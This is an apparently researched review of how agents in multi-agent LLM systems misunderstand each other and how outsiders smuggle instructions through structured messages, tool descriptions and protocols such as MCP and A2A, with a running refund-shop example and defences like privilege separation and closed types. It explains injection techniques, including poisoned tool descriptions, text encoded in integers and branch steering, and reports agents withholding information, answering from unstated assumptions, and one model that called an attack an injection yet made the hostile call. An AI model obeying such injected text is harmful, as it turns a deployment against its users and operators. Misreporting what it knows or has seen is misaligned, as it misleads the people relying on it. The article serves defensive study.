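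A short, targeted question may be a good compromise. *AgentAsk* adds a separate model that reads each hand-off and decides whether to ask a question and which agent to ask. Across five benchmarks, the largest accuracy gain Lin and colleagues report is a modest 4.69%, with less than 10% extra time and cost.

### How often do agents fail to ask?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the most widely used classification of failures in agent teams, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 traces, which are complete records of a team's work on a task, from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8%, and withholding important information for 0.85%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found rather than shares of traces.

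In one example, an agent that operated a phone app knew which username format the app required but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the team kept trying to log in with the wrong name. Either agent could have prevented this. A required field for the username format could have too, if a designer had foreseen the need.

The percentages are rough. OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the traces, and in a test it found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4 models or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

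*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same categories to three small models and found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.85%, which is a share of failures. Training the models to collaborate reduced how often they went ahead without asking, but barely changed the rate of withholding, which was 18.7% afterward.

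Researchers draw different conclusions about message formats from MAST, in which about a third of failures involve coordination between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites that share and recommends fixed schemas for hand-offs, so that software can check whether a message is complete. It also quotes GitHub engineers who blamed unreliable prose hand-offs on "missing structure, not model capability". But Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats are often not enough, because agents fail to work out what their teammates need to know.

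The MAST data don't show which format leaves less room for misunderstanding, because Cemri and colleagues didn't run the same teams with different formats. But in the most common type of coordination failure, which makes up 13.2% of all failures, an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, and a better message format would hardly help with that.

Misunderstandings are also hard to count because they often produce no error. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), communication problems, including broken schemas and network failures, made up only 2.6% of the issues that developers reported. An agent that believes it has understood a message has no reason to ask for clarification. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that this belief can be wrong and that the logs may not show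 the mistake.

It therefore recommends that developers specify when agents should seek clarification. Ordinary code can enforce some of these rules. For example, if a refund request doesn't identify a charge and two charges on the order match the requested amount, code can put the task into A2A's input-required state without relying on a model to detect the ambiguity.

### Valid messages that shouldn't have been sent

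A message can be clear and valid and still be a mistake because the agent should have stayed silent, acted by itself or written to someone else. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes five ways in which this decision can go wrong. In the shop, they might look like this:

- The intake agent tells the payments agent that the customer is annoyed, which is relevant but doesn't change the refund.
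- It leaves out the cancelled card because that looks like a minor detail, although it changes where the money should go.
- It chooses between forwarding the complaint and replying to the customer, and never considers warning the payments agent.
- It treats two complaints alike because both mention a double charge, although one of the charges is only a temporary hold that the bank will release.
- It writes "refund immediately" instead of "please refund". Both become the same structured request, but the stronger wording leads the payments agent to skip a check.

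The paper's remedy is to choose the action, recipient and structured content before generating any wording. Its companion, *Communication Boundary Control for Safer Multi-Agent Language Agents* (2026), applies this to safety warnings, which an agent may fail to send, send to the wrong recipient or base on weak evidence. Both papers use small, controlled tests, which show that these errors can happen but not how often.

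The runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that some misunderstandings between agents are common. Lead agents had a directory of the other agents but often contacted nobody unless the task mentioned that someone else held a document. One legal agent described an expert report as "not provided" when it needed to ask another agent for it. Other agents sent requests about files that only the sender had. Some recipients pointed this out, while others answered from assumptions without saying they had never seen the files. A schema check would have passed these requests because it doesn't test whether the recipient has the information needed to answer.

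### When schema versions drift apart

Two agents can also misunderstand each other when they use different versions of a schema. If the new version renames or removes a field, a validator usually rejects the old message. A field that keeps its name but changes its meaning is more dangerous.

Suppose version 1 of the refund schema has a field `amount` in cents, with a maximum of 50,000, and version 2 switches to euros, with a maximum of 500. An agent still using version 1 sends 4850 to refund €48.50, and the new validator rejects it. But if the agent sends 450 to refund €4.50, the message passes and the customer receives €450. In prose, "€4.50" would have kept its meaning. Naming the field `amount_cents` would also make this mistake less likely, because a designer switching to euros would have an obvious reason to rename it.

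New optional fields can also cause misunderstandings. Suppose the shop adds `hold_until`, so that the policy agent can delay a refund until the shirt is back. If the payments company still uses the old schema and ignores unknown fields, it pays immediately. If its schema has `"additionalProperties": false`, it rejects the message, and the shop finds out that the versions differ. Strict schemas therefore cause more errors during an update but fewer misunderstandings.

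A2A's version header gives the version of the protocol, not of the shop's refund schema, so it doesn't solve this. The message needs a separate schema version, and the receiver has to reject versions it doesn't support. Even this check fails if developers change a meaning without changing the schema, as Singh's point about undocumented meanings suggests they will. If the shop decides that `approved` now requires a manager's signature but tells only its own developers, both companies will still have the same version number.

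## Can instructions be smuggled through structured messages?

Yes, a message can satisfy its schema and still carry an outsider's instruction to the model that reads it, because a validator checks whether a field holds a string, and an instruction is a string. How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) hid instructions in what an MCP server sends to an agent. The attacks succeeded about half the time against Amazon Nova Pro and in 0.4% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.

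### How valid JSON carries an attack

If the intake agent copies a hostile sentence from the customer's email into its summary, its message to the policy agent might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "complaint",
  "order_id": 7731,
  "summary": "Customer reports a double charge. [sentence from the email]"
}
```

The parser reads this correctly and treats the whole summary as data. If the sentence contained quotation marks, JSON would mark them with backslashes, so the outsider's text couldn't end the field early and start a new one.

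The separation ends when other software renders the message for the policy agent:

```
[MESSAGE from intake-agent]
Type: complaint
Order: 7731
Summary: Customer reports a double charge. [sentence from the email]
```

The outsider's sentence now reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as its standing instructions, and the model has to infer from context which parts to obey. The sentence also appears to come from the intake agent, which the policy agent has good reason to trust, rather than from the stranger who wrote the email.

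Database programmers had a similar problem and solved it by sending commands and values separately, so that a database never reads a customer's name as part of a command. Language models have no such separation. Their makers train them to give system messages priority over other text, but that training can fail, and a model may then follow an instruction that someone has put in a data field.

Constrained decoding doesn't help, since it controls where the summary begins and ends but not what the intake agent writes in it. Telling the agent not to copy from the email wouldn't be enough either, because a paraphrase can convey the same demand. Some demands also belong in the summary, since the policy agent should know if the customer wants both charges back. The harm comes when an agent treats her wish as an order, for example if the payments agent refunds both charges before anyone has decided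 whether to.

### Four ways in

An outsider can most easily smuggle instructions through free-text fields such as `summary`, `note` and `reason`, or through the text parts of tool results, including the explanation that comes with an MCP error. They only have to get the text into a document, web page or email that an agent will read and pass on.

Tool descriptions are another route for smuggled instructions, because the server's operator writes them and the model reads them before it starts any task. The schema also contains prose, because each parameter can have its own description. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that all of them insert tool descriptions into the model's prompt without checking them. Pydantic AI, a framework known for strict typing, verifies the structure of a tool's schema, but its type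 checker accepts any string as a description.

Filtering descriptions is difficult because harmless ones also contain instructions. For example, the description of the refund tool discussed earlier includes an instruction to use it only after policy approval. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine simply pointed the model to a more suitable tool.

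An attacker can also imitate the formatting of system messages, so that the text inside a field looks like a command from the software. The parser still treats the text as data, but the model may follow it as a command. This doesn't always work. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers attacked working agents, one agent refused fake commands written as JSON and XML, though a single refusal doesn't establish how other models would react.

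Finally, instructions can enter through a changed schema. A tool may be harmless when the shop reviews it, but its server may later add a field or reword a description. Strict validation against the old schema would stop an added field, unless the client automatically fetches the latest definition. Code could catch the change by storing a fingerprint of each definition and comparing it with the current definition's fingerprint at the next connection. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested does this.

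### Six agents and fourteen attacks

Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks inside a team of agents in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, with an orchestrator dividing the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 hostile texts for each of 14 types of attack and rewrote the ones that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

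Each reported rate is the highest among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, so it describes whichever model did worst on that attack. All three models are now old.

All four entry points worked. Instructions hidden in documents succeeded in 48% of attempts, poisoned tool descriptions in 42% and changed schemas in 38%. Imitated system formatting succeeded in 34% of attempts when it came from another agent and in 18% when it came from the user. This difference is what one would expect if agents trust each other more than they trust people, but the two tests had different targets, so it doesn't cleanly measure the difference in trust.

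Paul and Nandy then tested four defences, first separately and then together:

| Defence | Attacks through user input | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
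| Monitoring of message traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The boundary checks consisted of schema validation, a small classifier trained to recognise instructions, and a length limit. Together they reduced attacks through tool outputs by more than three quarters. The experiment can't show how much of that reduction came from the schema, but the classifier probably accounted for most of it, because schema validation can't distinguish a hostile string from a harmless one.

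The same checks had no effect on messages between agents, which is strange because Paul and Nandy applied them to every message that entered or left an agent. The length limit was also meant specifically to stop one of the four attacks in that column, in which overlong messages push standing instructions out of a model's working text. Paul and Nandy don't explain the result. Perhaps the classifier struggled because agents legitimately send each other instructions all the time, but that wouldn't explain why the length limit had no effect.

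Signing had the opposite pattern. A digital signature is a code calculated from a message and a secret key. It lets the recipient verify the sender and detect any changes to the message. Each message also had a provenance record listing its source agent, the task and any earlier contributors. Receiving agents set aside unsigned messages, and the attack success rate between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%.

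That drop is hard to reconcile with how Paul and Nandy define the attacks. In the most successful one, a compromised agent writes hostile instructions into its own output. The attacker has tricked this agent but doesn't control it, so the agent still has its key, and the software should sign its message as usual. In the shop, the intake agent's summary would have a valid signature even with the customer's sentence in it, because signing stops outsiders from posing as the agent but doesn't stop them from writing to it.

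The result would make sense if the test inserted hostile messages into the channel without a key. But then it measured forgery and left out cases where an agent is tricked, which are the more likely problem in a shop that reads emails from strangers. The provenance record could help in those cases if some rule used it. For instance, the payments step could refuse any refund that traces back to outside text unless the policy agent had approved it. The only rule that Paul and Nandy describe is to reject unsigned messages.

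Some of the arithmetic doesn't work either. Paul and Nandy name three inter-agent attacks that signing prevents, and the overlong message isn't among them. If that attack had kept its success rate of 28% and the other three had fallen to zero, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%. They also give a combined success rate of 4.2% with all four defences in place, but the last row of the table averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. Either figure would be a large improvement on 31%, but the inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

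The restriction on tools has a sounder basis, because a gateway enforces it even if the model has been fooled. A retrieval agent without access to the payment tool, for example, can't issue a refund. The restriction left attacks between agents at 31%, presumably because they could succeed through tools the agents were allowed to use, such as the payments agent's payment tool.

The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job in which agents exchanged 15 messages. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, which could be a nuisance when agents exchange many messages. Paul and Nandy warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often than the fixed set of attack texts they tested.

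### Poisoned tools in 2025 and 2026

There is more evidence about tools than about messages between agents. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case added a tool with a poisoned description. Reading that description could be enough to change how the agent used the legitimate tools, without running the poisoned one. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases.

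The most effective kind of attack altered one argument in a call the user had requested, and it succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that triggered a different call succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on the type. An altered argument is especially hard for a validator to catch. If the refund tool had a field for the destination card, a poisoned description might get the agent to fill in a different card while leaving the order, amount and reason correct. The call would pass its schema, and only a comparison with the original payment would reveal the change.

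Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to better instruction-following. Switching on the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models raised the average attack success rate from 15% to 44.5%.

The tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, which ran in July 2026, give a more mixed picture. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each through eleven frameworks and through a direct connection without one. The overall success rate was 22.9%. Some of the results by model were:

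| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, so greater capability doesn't have to mean greater vulnerability. But Mistral's newer model did much worse than its predecessor. In 4 of the 10 attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the hostile call.

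The drop from 36.5% to 22.9% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies tested different sets of models, with different attacks and definitions of success. Even for the same model, DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 70.9% in *MCPTox* and 3.6% in the 2026 tests.

In the newer study, 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks delivered a planted secret to the attackers' server. This number understates the danger because in 1,067 other cases the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the request and sent nothing.

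The choice of framework made little difference. Eight frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the direct connection had 25.3%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. This rule is a small example of structure giving real protection, because code can detect a duplicate name with certainty before any model reads the tool's description. In AG2, which had the lowest rate (4.6%), the models still tried to make the outgoing calls that the attacks requested, but the software rarely completed them.

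Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would already need control of the MCP server, which its documentation describes as trusted. The attack does require that control, but many companies install servers written by strangers. Another report to LangChain concerned code that silently skipped JSON Schema validation for MCP tools, which the company said was intended. A developer who publishes a strict schema therefore can't assume that the software calling the tool will enforce it.

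*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests that better models help against attacks that depend on the wording of a tool's description, but do little against attacks that exploit weaknesses in the protocol. It tested WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents, with two older models and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The average success rate of five wording attacks fell from about 39% with the older models to 30% with the newer ones. Two protocol attacks, which exploited software flaws that a model can't fix by reading carefully, succeeded every time with the older models and 97% of the time with the newer ones.

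### From one protocol to the next

In a system that uses both MCP and A2A, an instruction that enters through one protocol can continue through the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, calls this protocol pivoting. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a typical sequence. An agent reads hostile text and calls an MCP tool on the company's internal network. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because it came from a fellow agent. The second agent may then deal with an outside company in the first agent's name.

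An earlier preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), also describes the reverse route, in which a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A to reach tools behind MCP. It argues that each protocol's designers assumed their protocol would operate alone. In the shop, the payments company might have strict rules for requests from customers and looser ones for those from the shop's policy agent. A customer whose words reach the payments agent through the policy agent would then face the looser rules.

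In October 2026 the press reported a series of Mohiuddin's findings. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, reported that he had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. Another Russian report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), identifies two of the flaws, one in a Google toolbox that connects agents to databases and the other in a Rapid7 tool for exporting data. The Rapid7 flaw let an attacker insert data into a query and had a severity score of only 2.7 out of 10.

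The Google flaw shows how a correctly formed message can carry a dangerous value. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that the toolbox cleaned the arguments it received, but the part that fetched web addresses followed redirects without checking where they led. A hostile prompt could supply a `path` argument that would send the server to internal addresses that outsiders couldn't reach directly. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0.

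A stricter type for `path` might not have helped, because the danger came from where the redirect sent the server. Syed's draft therefore recommends checking the address when the server connects rather than when the software parses the message. More generally, it says that servers must treat every argument as untrusted, since the model that wrote it may have read hostile text.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec responded that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack starts, because a model still has to treat an outsider's text as an instruction. The new name is useful for the next stage, when the request gains permissions that its author never had. A company can limit this second stage, even if its models sometimes follow injected instructions, by requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions at each agent and checking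 whose request an agent is ultimately carrying out.

There is still little public evidence of instructions being smuggled through long chains of agents. The NVD entry describes a flaw in a single server and doesn't mention other agents. As of June, Syed had tried his scanner for such flaws only on purpose-built test servers. The two press reports explain the general pattern but not how far an instruction travelled in any of the affected organisations.

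Because A2A supports long conversations, a hostile remote agent can also pause a task, supposedly to ask a question, and slip in extra instructions between the original request and the final answer. Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks call this agent session smuggling. Each message can be valid A2A, and checking credentials may not help because the remote agent can be the agent it claims to be.

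### Has anyone tested the format alone?

A hostile instruction could be either less or more dangerous in a JSON field than in a paragraph of prose. Models have seen a great deal of JSON in which strings are just data, so they may be less inclined to obey instructions they find there. But a field name such as `required_action` might make an outsider's words seem more authoritative than they would in a chatty email.

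A fair test would send the same sentence as a structured message and as free-form text to the same model, in the same position in the prompt and under the same sender's name. I found no experiment that does this. Paul and Nandy compared defences rather than formats, and all the attacks in *MCPTox* came through tool descriptions.

The July 2026 tests provide the closest thing to a comparison, though they weren't designed to make one. Attacks succeeded most often, 34.4% of the time, against the framework smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code with written explanations. Most of the other frameworks use structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli think that models may have learned to be careful with structured definitions in particular. But smolagents also has the model act by writing code, and it checks tool calls less, so the way it presents tools may not be the cause.

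Wang and colleagues showed why position has to stay the same when formats are compared. They took hostile instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B, these succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning switched on. Attackers fit their text to the place where it will appear. A test that used the same sentence in prose and JSON could therefore make a format look safer than it would be against an attack written for it.

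Two other experiments vary the wording of the attack or the defences against it, but neither compares prose with JSON in messages between agents. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tried four styles of hostile text on GPT-4o-mini. Success rates ranged from 25% for neutral wording to 75% for text that adopted a persona, but with 20 attempts per style, none of the differences it tested was statistically significant. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) compares the components of protective envelopes for a single agent and expects their effect to depend on the content and the underlying model.

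Such a comparison would also have to be large. If 31% of attacks succeeded in prose and 25% in JSON, researchers would need nearly 900 attempts in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to test several models, because the rates vary widely between them. And they could include only messages with room for free text, because the hostile sentence wouldn't fit into a message made entirely of closed types.

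## Can closed types rule smuggling out?

If every value is tightly limited and no other outside text reaches the agent that acts, closed types can keep an outsider's instructions away from that agent, but they can't keep false values out of permitted fields. A customer could no longer use an email to tell the payments agent to refund both charges, but might still persuade the agent that reads the email to falsely report a parcel as missing.

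### Separate agents for reading and acting

The protection starts with privilege separation, in which the developer has one agent read untrusted text without any tools that could do harm, and gives the tools to another agent that never reads the text. The idea comes from operating systems, where programmers split a program so that the part exposed to strangers has few permissions.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied it to language models. His design has a quarantined model that reads, a privileged model that acts, and a controller, which is ordinary software that passes things between them. Suppose an employee of the shop asks for a summary of the latest complaint:

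1. The privileged model requests the latest complaint. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks to display `$VAR2`. The controller puts the summary on the employee's screen.

The privileged model receives the variables' names but never their contents. If the email contains an order to refund both charges, the quarantined model may follow it but has no tool for issuing refunds. It can only write a misleading summary, which might still fool the employee. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that leaks text to the privileged model removes the protection.

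Opaque variables are enough when the steps are the same whatever the text contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks data-independent. In a data-dependent task, the right next step depends on the content, so an agent that can't see any of it has to guess. The refund task is data-dependent because the policy agent needs to know whether the customer is complaining about a duplicate charge or a torn shirt.

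Costa and colleagues classified about a fifth of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent. AgentDojo is a common test of agents that handle office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. The data-dependent share was 5% for office work but over 40% for banking and Slack.

Willison had already made an exception that let the quarantined model sort a text into fixed categories, as long as software checked that its answer was one of them. Costa and colleagues developed this into a ranking of types by how much information they can hold, from true-or-false values up to strings. A true-or-false answer limits the outsider's influence to one bit. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that Costa and colleagues never used this option in their own tests.

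### Numbers and choices instead of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents around the idea. The reading agent may send the acting agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list vetted by the developer. A message can combine several such fields and include short lists of them. Any other content must stay in opaque variables. Constrained decoding enforces the schema.

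In the shop, the intake agent could turn the customer's email into this:

```
{
  "complaint": "duplicate_charge",
  "order_id": 7731,
  "charges_reported": 2,
  "card_cancelled": true
}
```

The last field preserves the fact about the cancelled card, if the designer thinks of it in advance.

The first of the three agents shops in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. The reading agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review has little effect. Jacob and colleagues ran 500 shopping requests five times each and counted a request as successful if three runs earned full marks. In the attack, a review of the right product contained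 an instruction to leave the page and buy something else.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. Jacob and colleagues generated calendars for 200 invented people and grouped them into 100 pairs, with an agent for each person. The reading agent converts the email thread into a list of proposed times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. Details such as the meeting place go into an opaque variable. In the attack, the other person's agent asked for the user's whole calendar. Every private event contained a marker phrase, and the attack succeeded if that phrase appeared in an outgoing email.

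The third agent repairs software. It worked on 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that users reported in open-source projects. The hidden instruction told the agent to create an unrelated file. The reading agent's message might look like this:

```
{
  "bug_category": "missing or incorrect return value",
  "fix_scope": "small localized fix",
  "code_regions": [
    { "file_index": 412,
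      "role": "region suspected to contain the bug",
      "start_line": 88,
      "end_line": 97 }
  ]
}
```

The message identifies the file by number, and software looks up the file's name in the project's own file list. A planner that has never seen the bug report then reads this message and a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans. The plans can be in prose because no outside text has reached the planner. A judge model that has seen the bug report picks the best plan, but it returns only the plan's number.

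| Task (model) | Success without separation | Success with separation | Attacks without separation | Attacks with separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Closed types do not measurably reduce performance in shopping or scheduling, where the differences are three requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100. Closed types suit scheduling well because the acting agent needs little besides the proposed times.

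The shopping result is weaker evidence about usefulness. WebShop scores a purchase by how well it matches the requested features and price, and the reviews were added to it. An agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well, but Jacob and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The agent repaired 123 of the 180 bugs without separation but only 81 with it. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the explanations in the bug reports, which the schema can't convey. A user might write that a function should return an empty list when it finds nothing. The message above can give the location and mark the return value as wrong, but it can't specify what the value should be, so the acting agent has to work that out from the code.

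Some information is still much better than none. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested complete separation on 232 bugs from the same collection, also with GPT-5.2. The acting agent received nothing from the bug report and fixed none of the bugs.

Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to develop the bug-fixing schema. The method in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) could reduce such work, because it has a model specify before each tool call what data the tool should return and what constraints the values should satisfy. But if the specification allows a string, an instruction may satisfy it.

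### How much can a message carry?

A message with N possible versions can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11, or 121, possible combinations, so they can carry at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. 200 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits, which is almost 500 times as much.

The refund message with only closed types falls between the two, if the designer sets a limit for every field:

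| Field | Permitted values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| `charge_number` | 10 | 3.3 |
| `amount_cents` | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| `reason` | 3 | 1.6 |
| `skip_if_refunded` | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 38.1 |

If the schema permits only refunds in euros, the action and the currency carry no information. The whole message can then carry 38 bits, about as much as two or three tokens of free text, which leaves an outsider almost no room for an instruction. But 38 bits are enough to select any order and any amount up to €500. Low capacity limits what an outsider can say to the acting agent much more than it limits how much money a wrong message can cost.

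### Text hidden in numbers

The limits in the table matter because an integer without a maximum can hold a text of any length. If each letter becomes its two-digit place in the alphabet, from 01 to 26, "refund both" turns into this:

```
"order_id": 18050621140402152008
```

A validator that checks only for an integer will accept a large number that encodes words. The MCP refund tool described earlier has this gap because its `order_id` has no maximum. A long list of small numbers could encode the same words, so Jacob and colleagues keep lists short. Their general description of the permitted types sets no maximum for integers, although some of their fields, such as the review scores, have a range.

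The acting agent would have to notice that the number encodes text and then obey that text. That seems unlikely unless something else in the prompt suggests decoding the number, and none of the three experiments tried such an attack. A developer can avoid the problem by setting a maximum, since an order number below 100,000 has room for only two letters in this code.

Text can also bypass the typed values. If the schema permits extra fields, an outsider may be able to put words into a field's name. Error messages can leak text too. Suppose the validator rejects a message because `reason` contains a sentence from the email, and the software then sends the acting agent an error message that quotes the sentence. The acting agent then reads the outsider's text even though the original message was rejected. Sending an error code without the rejected value would prevent this.

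### False values in valid fields

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which false information leads an agent to do something harmful while it tries to help. For example, a user may ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent may follow an attacker's guide and install malicious software.

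In the shop, a customer's email might persuade the intake agent to send this about a parcel that arrived last week:

```
{
  "complaint": "not_delivered",
  "order_id": 7731
}
```

Both values are valid, and a payments agent that trusts them will refund an order the customer has already received. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee because it doesn't change the agent's assigned task, though they acknowledge that it can do harm. This is a sensible definition of prompt injection, but it means the guarantee doesn't protect the shop from losing the money.

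A customer can lie in an email without using injection, but injection may also get the reading agent to report something that the email doesn't claim. If the schema had a `manager_approved` field, for example, a hidden instruction might get the agent to set it to true. The schema should therefore give the reading agent only fields that an untrusted customer could reasonably fill in. Approvals, payments and delivery status should come from the shop's own records.

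Opaque variables can also hold harmful values. Suppose the email gives a new card number for the refund, and the software passes it along as `$CARD`. The acting agent never reads the number, so it can't pick up instructions from the email. But if a thief wrote the email, the money still goes to the thief's card. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds, in a formal model, that separation stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value the plan uses.

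Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, addresses this by tagging each value with its source. The acting model writes its plan as a short program, and software checks the tags before each tool call. A shop could forbid refunds to any card number that came from an email. Willison welcomed CaMeL as a fix for a flaw in his own design. But tags that follow only the data can miss cases where an untrusted value decides which part of the plan runs.

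*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks on such decisions branch steering. The paper's agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner writes the complete plan, with about 40 branches on average, before anything appears on the screen. A second model then looks at the screen and reports what it finds, partly as yes-or-no answers that select the next branch. An outsider can't add a step to the plan, but a false answer can send the agent down a planned branch that does what the attacker wants.

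Foerster and colleagues tricked the second model with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught some of these fakes but missed others. Asking another model to check was also unreliable, and an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels got past even the strictest version of that check.

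One false yes can therefore be enough, although it carries only a single bit. But according to Foerster and colleagues, steering becomes harder when an attack, such as a transfer of money, requires several false answers that fit a particular plan. A refund that depends on both the delivery and payment records would be similarly hard to steer, especially if code reads both records directly.

### Separation without closed types

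Several systems from 2026 separate reading from acting but let some text through. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tried to measure how much of the protection comes from separation and how much from JSON. They started with 649 hostile emails that had all succeeded against a single email assistant running on gpt-5-mini.

| Set-up | Successful attacks (out of 649) |
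|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 |
| One agent with JSON summaries | 92 |
| Separate reader and sender, free text | 2 |
| Separate reader and sender, JSON | 0 |

Separation clearly accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The effect of JSON is harder to judge. Cheng and Tsao chose these emails because each had succeeded once, and some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, so the difference between two successes and none could be due to chance.

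The JSON also had a free-text summary field, and injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The zero in the last row measures how one model responded to these attacks. With closed types, the summaries couldn't have contained the attackers' sentences.

In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), helper agents call the tools, and only values that pass a schema check return to the main agent. This keeps long tool outputs out of the main agent's working text, where it would reread a hostile instruction at every later step. On AgentDojo, 2.19% of attacks succeeded with this isolation alone and 0.78% with extra checks. Both rates are low, but they show that a schema check alone doesn't guarantee safety.

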